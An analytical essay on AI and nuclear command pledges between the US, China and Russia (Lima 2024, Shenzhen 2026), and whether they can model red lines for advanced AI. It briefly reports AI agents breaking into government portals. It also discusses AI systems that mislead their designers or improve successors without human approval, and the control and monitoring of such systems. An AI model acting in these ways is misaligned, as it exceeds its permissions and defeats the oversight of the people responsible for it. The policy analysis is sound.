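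Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the target country would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. This proposal goes beyond the Lima sentence, since a state could have humans make every launch decision and still let software start an attack on a rival's warning network.

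Jiang proposed banning AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one, each government could use the same words to justify a different degree of automation.

His other main proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. Suppose American software gets into a Chinese early-warning network at night, and an American officer calls to explain that it has malfunctioned. The call alone would not show that the explanation is true, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would want China to believe the same thing. The officer could make the explanation more credible by sharing information an attacker would withhold, such as the technical details China needs to remove the software.

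A hotline also depends on Chinese officials answering it. Freeman doubts that the existing military hotline would be useful, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks a Chinese reply may take days, while an automated exchange of cyberattacks could escalate in minutes.

Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals, but something close to the hotline soon came up in official talks. Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026) reported that a journalist asked the foreign ministry on 24 September, the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, whether China had agreed to a formal mechanism that included an emergency line for AI safety incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the mechanism after talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Four days later, Sina reported, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told a press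 conference that both sides had agreed to establish an AI dialogue mechanism.

Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and they would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The quoted phrase comes closest to the nuclear pledge, but he didn't mention nuclear command as a subject for the dialogue. When the Shenzhen summit took place on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

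### Shenzhen

For about a week in November 2026, the United States, China and Russia seemed close to a joint commitment on AI in nuclear command. On 11 November the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that their talks might lead to a promise to control the use of AI in nuclear weapons. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中俄美据报争取在APEC会谈前 敲定核武领域AI议程*, which relayed the report, negotiators had largely set aside the war in Ukraine and the denuclearization of the Korean peninsula to focus on subjects where they might agree, especially AI in nuclear command and control. Working-level teams had discussed AI in key weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war.

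The statement against nuclear war that Xi, Putin and Trump issued on 19 November doesn't mention AI, human control or nuclear command. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points, covering reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

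*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar texts, which differ mainly in the order of the countries and leaders. A difference between versions therefore doesn't explain the omission. Newsweek printed the declaration with hostile comments. Its editor Shane Croucher wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) that what the leaders had agreed on would fit on an index card and probably belonged in the trash.

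It isn't known why the leaders did not make the reported commitment on AI, or how close the negotiators had come to agreeing on it. Russia's reported fear that formal limits would restrict its military is one possible reason. The leaders may also have run out of time, or the newspaper's sources may have exaggerated.

The next day Bessent described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. He told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* includes a third version, in which both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

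These versions differ in scope. The first rules out software making any military decision without a person, as when a ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile. The second and third probably allow this, since one interception is hardly a major action. The third also covers only the start of an operation, so software could choose every later target. All three would presumably forbid an automated nuclear launch, but Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) shows that Bessent mentioned nuclear weapons separately, in describing a discussion about limiting their growth.

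China's official account supports only part of what he said. According to Xinhua's summary of the Xi–Trump meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The summary doesn't mention military decisions. It also presents the remark as Xi's opinion, whereas it records that the two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. Xi had said much the same at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026).

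In that summary, Beijing confirms a general wish for human control but not the military commitment that Bessent described. By Vaddi's test, which is whether the same sentence appears in both readouts, Shenzhen produced less than Lima. Bessent's broader version is one side's account, given in a television interview.

Trump's remarks make the understanding look even looser. He told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits on AI would be good. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they hadn't discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). At the Asia-Pacific summit he had just promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of AI. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China, according to Faisal. Those positions are compatible if he wants the two governments to write their own rules, but he didn't say what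 the rules would be.

| Date | Event | Was AI in nuclear command a subject? |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US–China AI talks in Geneva | Not in the published summaries |
| July 2024 | China suspends arms control consultations | No; the dispute was over Taiwan |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the Lima statement | Only the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | Sisson and Jiang publish their proposals | Yes, but neither government endorsed them |
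| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on an incident channel and an AI dialogue | Not among the tasks Bessent listed |
| Early November 2026 | Three-way negotiations before Shenzhen | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen declaration | No |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent describes a Trump–Xi understanding | Only by implication |

### Incidents, summits or the pledge

The two governments opened the channel in September, twenty-two months after the Lima pledge. A change of American president and a trade dispute could account for some of the delay, so the gap doesn't prove that the pledge had no effect. Its effect depends on whether the governments would have opened the channel without it.

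Summit diplomacy alone might have been enough to open talks. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December. Leaders who meet so often want something to announce, and their officials look for suitable subjects. In July, China's foreign ministry was already promising to carry out an "important consensus" on AI between the two leaders, according to the Chinese state news site China.com.cn. The ministry was evidently referring to something Trump and Xi had discussed, and they had met in Beijing two months earlier.

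AI incidents gave them another reason to talk. Veja mentions OpenAI agents that broke into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. OpenAI disclosed the US cases only around the time of the September summit, after Bessent had described the channel, so they can hardly have prompted it. Earlier incidents that summer may have contributed. Frightening events have led rivals to take similar measures before. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 without first agreeing on a principle about nuclear command.

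The pledge is also unlikely to have led to the September dialogue, given who runs it. Bessent and He Lifeng, who mainly handle economic relations, set it up, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the Lima sentence had allowed arms control officials to meet, one would expect them to be in charge and nuclear command to be on the agenda. China's foreign ministry does assign AI to its arms control department, while several agencies share responsibility in Washington. But UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* names no defence minister from either country among the officials who joined the leaders in Shenzhen.

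The pledge also didn't give the two countries a shared vocabulary. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control closely matches one in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in October 2023, a year before Lima. The Americans now call the whole subject "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this in September, China's foreign ministry said that China respected the American term, according to China Military Online. Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting uses both terms, with Xi talking about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence.

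The pledge more plausibly had some influence on the experts and the Shenzhen negotiators. The Straits Times describes Jiang's nuclear red lines as building on the principle from Lima. The experts' dialogue began five years before the pledge, so the pledge didn't bring them together, but it may have helped shape what they proposed. If the *South China Morning Post*'s sources were right, diplomats who needed a subject on which three rivals might agree chose AI in nuclear command. The pledge would have made that choice easier, because China and the United States had already agreed on part of the subject.

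Russia had no such sentence with either of them, and its reported objections may have kept the subject out of the declaration. A defender of the pledges could infer that talks go further between states that have already agreed on a principle. But Russia may have avoided agreeing on one because it wants to keep its military options, the same reason it resisted in Shenzhen. That would be another case of screening, in which the pledge shows which governments were already willing to talk but doesn't make them more willing.

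On this evidence, the incident channel would very probably exist even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons in Lima. The pledge more plausibly helped put nuclear command on the agenda for Shenzhen, but the negotiation there produced no public commitment.

### Whether an easy sentence replaces harder talks

Some critics worry that the pledges displace harder negotiations. Leaders have little time together and want to show success. If they can announce that humans will control nuclear weapons, they may feel less pressure to negotiate over the number of warheads, the inspection of command systems or the meaning of "control". The pledges do this harm only if harder talks were possible and the pledges made them less likely.

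The first condition looks doubtful for Lima. China had suspended arms control consultations four months earlier, so the pledge didn't displace any ongoing ones. It may have made the suspension less embarrassing, since Xi could appear responsible on nuclear weapons without resuming the consultations. But he might have kept them suspended anyway, especially with Biden about to leave office.

The Shenzhen declaration contained no promise about AI, so such a promise can't have taken the place of nuclear arms control there. If any sentence did, it was the one about nuclear war. The leaders announced no limits on weapons and set no time frame for their dialogue. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but called for "much more than rhetoric", Reuters reported. The need for arms control was greater than in 2024, because New START, the last treaty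 limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February 2026.

Trump had insisted on making nuclear arms control a central topic. On the flight home, according to UDN, he complained that it was very hard to get someone with 4,000 nuclear weapons to give up half of them. China had long resisted such negotiations. It seems more likely that the leaders settled for a familiar sentence because they couldn't agree on limits than that the sentence kept them from agreeing.

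Statements that are easy to agree on seem neither to guarantee nor to prevent serious negotiation. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Their negotiators had been discussing missiles since March, and in the same joint statement the leaders endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arsenals and asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk. Two years later, their governments had agreed to open the centres and signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated the sentence in January 2022. The following month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on heightened alert, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START.

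Reagan and Gorbachev attached their sentence to work that officials had already begun and would have to report on. The five governments set no comparable tasks in January 2022. The Lima sentence is closer to the 2022 case, because no one was assigned to define human control or compare launch procedures.

The substitution objection is more persuasive when applied to this unfinished work. A vague phrase lets both governments claim agreement, and either may then prefer not to find out how much they disagree. Suppose Chinese officials think human control requires an officer who can suspend a system, while American officials think it requires one who approves each critical step. Discussing the difference could lose them the one sentence they agree on, so they may avoid it. Each could then keep praising the sentence while automating stages that the other thinks a person still controls. Jiang proposed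 a shared definition to prevent this, and two months later Trump said that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions of their limits on AI.

Officials will have at least two places to raise the question. In their dialogue, the United States and China are supposed to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of AI, and the three powers have promised to discuss nuclear risks. Russia argued at the United Nations in 2025 that governments shouldn't separate nuclear AI from strategic stability, and in Shenzhen all three leaders committed to maintaining it. Russia would therefore find it awkward to argue that nuclear AI doesn't belong in talks on nuclear risks, though it could still refuse to discuss Perimeter.

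## Whether the pledges are a model for red lines on advanced AI

Some people value the Lima sentence mainly as a possible precedent. If the United States and China could agree on one thing that AI must not do, perhaps they could agree on other red lines, such as AI copying itself or helping terrorists make biological weapons.

The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* make this comparison most directly. Their appeal, launched at the UN in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Their first example is a ban on delegating to AI "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions", which they describe as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China". This overstates the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

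Others draw the comparison more cautiously. Sullivan argues only that the sentence showed the two countries could manage a risk together while competing. Chinese and Western scientists proposed their own red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing, eight months before the Lima meeting. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore cites a precedent from the Cold War, when scientists and governments coordinated to avoid nuclear war.

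The Rome Declaration of July 2026, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), includes both a ban on automated nuclear launch and a limit on AI systems that improve themselves, but does not present one as the model for the other. The European Leadership Network's commentary on it, *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), calls the Lima sentence "an encouraging precedent" but argues that nuclear weapons and general-purpose AI require different instruments.

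People who call the pledge a model may mean that it shows rivals can reach some agreement about AI, that governments can copy its form of a single short prohibition, or that they can extend its content to other uses of AI. Accepting one of these claims does not require accepting the others.

### What agreement in Lima proves

China and the United States had already shown that rivals can agree about AI when both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI safety, at a summit in Britain a year before Lima. The Lima agreement added a specific limit on a military use.

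Lima also concerned an unusually easy subject. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found machine launch "relatively easy to disavow". It suggests that cooperation may have more potential on AI and nuclear weapons than in other areas of AI. That is a good reason to pursue talks on nuclear AI, but it weakens the case for treating Lima as a model, because agreement on an easy subject doesn't show that states can agree on harder ones.

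Agreement also doesn't guarantee compliance. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that Cold War rivals could cooperate. The rivals did negotiate and ratify it, but the Soviet Union violated it from the start.

### Copying the form

A short prohibition gives negotiators few words to argue over, requires neither side to reveal secrets, and is easy for the public to understand. But the Lima sentence was easy to accept partly because it left so much unspecified, and a red line in the same form would probably have the same weakness. The sentence omits what the European Leadership Network commentary lists as the minimum requirements for human control over nuclear use, which are that leaders know which assessments came from AI, can challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them.

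Pledges also suit some kinds of red line better than others. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes limits on harmful uses of AI by people from limits on harmful behaviour by AI systems. The nuclear pledges limit a use, so a government can comply by ordering its forces not to automate the launch decision.

Limits on an AI system's behaviour are different because a developer could sincerely promise to respect them and still fail. For example, one of the IDAIS red lines is that no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines, and nobody knows how to guarantee this. The IDAIS scientists therefore put the burden on developers to show, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems won't cross a line, and a one-sentence promise by two presidents would not provide that evidence.

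### Extending the content

Governments can more easily extend the content of the pledge if advanced AI resembles nuclear launch in the respects that made agreement possible.

One of these is a shared view of the catastrophe. Governments have known since 1945 roughly what a nuclear weapon does, and a mistaken launch could destroy the country that made the mistake. Sullivan notes that views on AI vary much more. Some expect a "normal" technology that takes decades to spread, while others expect an explosion of superintelligence within a few years. A government that expects AI to spread slowly has little reason to give up anything to prevent such an explosion.

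That gap may be narrowing. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in July that they "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing that work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that a team found common ground during six days of discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 about loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous for people to manage. But countries that agree on the danger may still be tempted to automate AI research because it might make them rich, which hardly anyone expects of automated nuclear launch.

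The largest difference is probably the money at stake. A limit on advanced AI could lose companies revenue and governments a military or economic lead, whereas a state loses no customers by keeping humans in charge of its nuclear weapons. The nuclear line is a special case even among weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) argues that limits on conventional autonomous weapons would be far harder to agree on, because militaries would give up the advantage of a faster response. Bessent's account of a wider US–China understanding on military AI would count against this argument if accurate, but China's summary doesn't confirm it.

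The difference in who controls the technology is harder to assess. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each controls its own. Sullivan points out that many private companies in the United States are competing to develop AI, so diplomacy has to involve more people. But he also considers the United States and China the only AI superpowers. If he is right, these two governments could regulate most of the leading developers under their own laws. They would also be enforcing limits on companies, whereas a government that makes a nuclear pledge has to restrain itself. These advantages matter only if the governments want to restrain their companies more than they want them to win the competition.

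In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) told the Rome assembly that AI company leaders "cannot be counted on" and called for legislation and international agreements. Perry World House sees some benefit in companies' involvement because their standards and testing practices are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them in an agreement.

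Red lines on advanced AI may be easier to verify than pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train the most capable models, which may make advanced AI easier to monitor than the software in a nuclear command system. Sullivan considers verification harder for AI than for nuclear arms, because counting missiles is easier than counting algorithms or working out everything an algorithm can do. But he is comparing AI with treaties on missiles and warheads, not pledges on human control.

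A training run on 100,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, would need 140 megawatts. That is more than the average use of 100,000 American homes, and a building that draws so much power is hard to hide. IDAIS proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Such checks would weaken as developers needed fewer chips for the same results. If the number of chips needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a run producing the same ability would need about 3,700 chips after three years.

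The pledge's content therefore extends most easily to dangers that neither government wants and that come mainly from third parties. Sullivan mentions terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons or paralyse infrastructure in either country. IDAIS scientists have also been moving in this direction. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that they set priorities for cyber and biological risks at their fifth meeting and treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges. A red line against helping terrorists would still impose costs on companies, but neither government would give up a weapon it wanted.

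### A ban on unapproved successors

A ban on AI systems improving their successors without human approval is a harder case. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. In recursive self-improvement, a system would do all the work of building a better system, which would then build a better one still. AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it.

The three proposals set different limits on AI self-improvement. IDAIS would not let any AI system copy or improve itself, including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the language of nuclear command, this would keep a human in the loop. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as an example a ban on systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's Rome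 Declaration would accept a human on the loop, because it opposed fully automated self-improvement only where people lack the means to monitor the systems and, if necessary, halt them.

| How the successor gets built | IDAIS | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Global Nobel Laureates Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes code, and engineers approve each change | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A manager approves a six-month project, and AI does all the work | Unclear, since people approve it but don't assist | Probably allowed | Allowed if people can monitor and halt it |
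| AI starts the work without approval, but staff can watch and stop it | Ruled out | Ruled out if the improvement is significant | Probably allowed |
| AI does all the work without approval, and nobody can stop it | Ruled out | Ruled out if the improvement is significant | Ruled out |

IDAIS refers to what a system is "able to" do, and the Global Call example to what it is "capable of", although the table treats the lines as limits on what systems do. On a strict reading, both wordings would ban a system that had the necessary skill and access, even if it always asked permission first.

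"Approval" is no easier to define here than in a warning centre. If AI proposes 2,000 changes a day and ten engineers each spend eight hours reviewing them, the company could truthfully say that a person had approved every change, even though each received an average of only 2.4 minutes of review.

A limit based on speed would avoid that problem, but it would not measure whether humans are in control. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A company could cross that threshold even if engineers approved every step, while a slower system that built successors without permission would stay below it.

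A developer that crosses a red line gains time. If each new model takes six months to build, including two months of human review, a developer that skips the review could build six models, rather than four, in two years. If each model also sped up work on the next, the developer's lead would grow further. Rivals would then have a stronger reason to drop their own reviews.

A breach could be discovered in several ways. Chip and power records might show that someone was training a large model, though not who had approved it. Employees might report it. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and lets its staff report possible violations of its policy anonymously. It has also promised that its published Risk Reports will cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders have nothing comparable for nuclear command. But Anthropic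 writes and redacts its reports itself, and a secret government project would publish none.

Under the earlier model, in which *b* is the gain from crossing a line and *c* the loss from breaking a promise not to, this pledge would often fail. Suppose a developer is tempted 90 per cent of the time, the gain when tempted is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and *c* is 2. The pledge prevents a crossing in 18 per cent of cases, and the developer crosses anyway in 72 per cent. The developer would comply only 28 per cent of the time, but the pledge would still prevent more breaches than the nuclear pledge in the first example.

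If inspections and fines raised *c* to 8, the AI pledge would prevent a crossing in 72 per cent of cases. A red line on successors therefore needs enforcement much more than a nuclear pledge does, since most states want to keep the nuclear pledge anyway. The red line could succeed with less enforcement if developers would skip human review only because they feared their rivals were doing so. Those developers would be in the position of the stag hunters, and a credible promise from everyone would reduce their temptation to skip review.

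### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can drop a voluntary commitment on AI when keeping it threatens to become expensive, as Anthropic did. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

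Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

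In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had been manageable, but some later ones might be impossible for a single company. It cited a finding by RAND, an American research organization, that nobody can yet secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Finally, the company had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American politics had turned against regulation.

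Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

Williams and Freund are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. They worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause the same alarm. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

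But Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The old policy let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked similar ones. It also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest change of policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

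Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible new system with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase is close to Fearon's idea of tying hands, and the case shows that a commitment is weak when whoever made it can undo it. Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge before keeping it required any sacrifice, much as Russia withdrew its no-first-use pledge in 1993.

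The policy may still have constrained the company for a time. Anthropic says it pushed staff to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company has kept. This is the company's own account, but accepting a burden in order to comply is one of the signs of constraint.

Anthropic also retained a promise to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't yet matched them. A willing player in a stag hunt behaves this way, but the evidence would be hard to get. If Anthropic had five such competitors and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all five were safe would be only 59 per cent. A law that bound all these companies would help more than another voluntary promise.

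Three days after dropping its commitment to pause, the company lost its federal business because it wouldn't remove its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It may have kept those limits but not the pause because a company that refuses a particular use loses some customers, while one that pauses could lose its place among the leading developers. If so, red lines on uses will hold up better under competition than red lines on development, though one company's decisions in a single week are weak evidence.

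### Whether easy agreements lead to harder ones

Defenders of the Lima sentence can reply that first agreements are supposed to be easy. Sullivan recalls that nuclear arms control took years to devise and decades of diplomacy to maintain, and he thinks AI diplomacy is at the start of a similarly ambitious effort.

The agreements to protect the ozone layer are a better precedent for red lines on advanced AI than most arms control agreements, because the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had a large market, as AI does. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna on a convention that required little beyond cooperation and research. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. But the delegates in Vienna had also asked for negotiations on a protocol, and chemical companies could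 develop substitutes. Biden and Xi scheduled no such negotiations in Lima, and a company that gives up a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute to sell.

Company policies provide some recent support. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A voluntary practice thus became a legal duty within about two years. But Anthropic describes the laws as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which is much easier than pausing development. Passing the laws also didn't require rival governments to agree.

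To show that the Lima sentence is leading to stricter agreements, its defenders would need a second limit that both governments publish in the same words and that stops something a company or military in one of the countries is doing or planning. They would also need accounts from the negotiators showing that the new limit built on the Lima sentence, since a frightening accident could produce the same limit without it. A smaller step would be for officials to define human control for nuclear command and then use that definition for another kind of AI system. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, but the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued six weeks before that deadline didn't mention AI.
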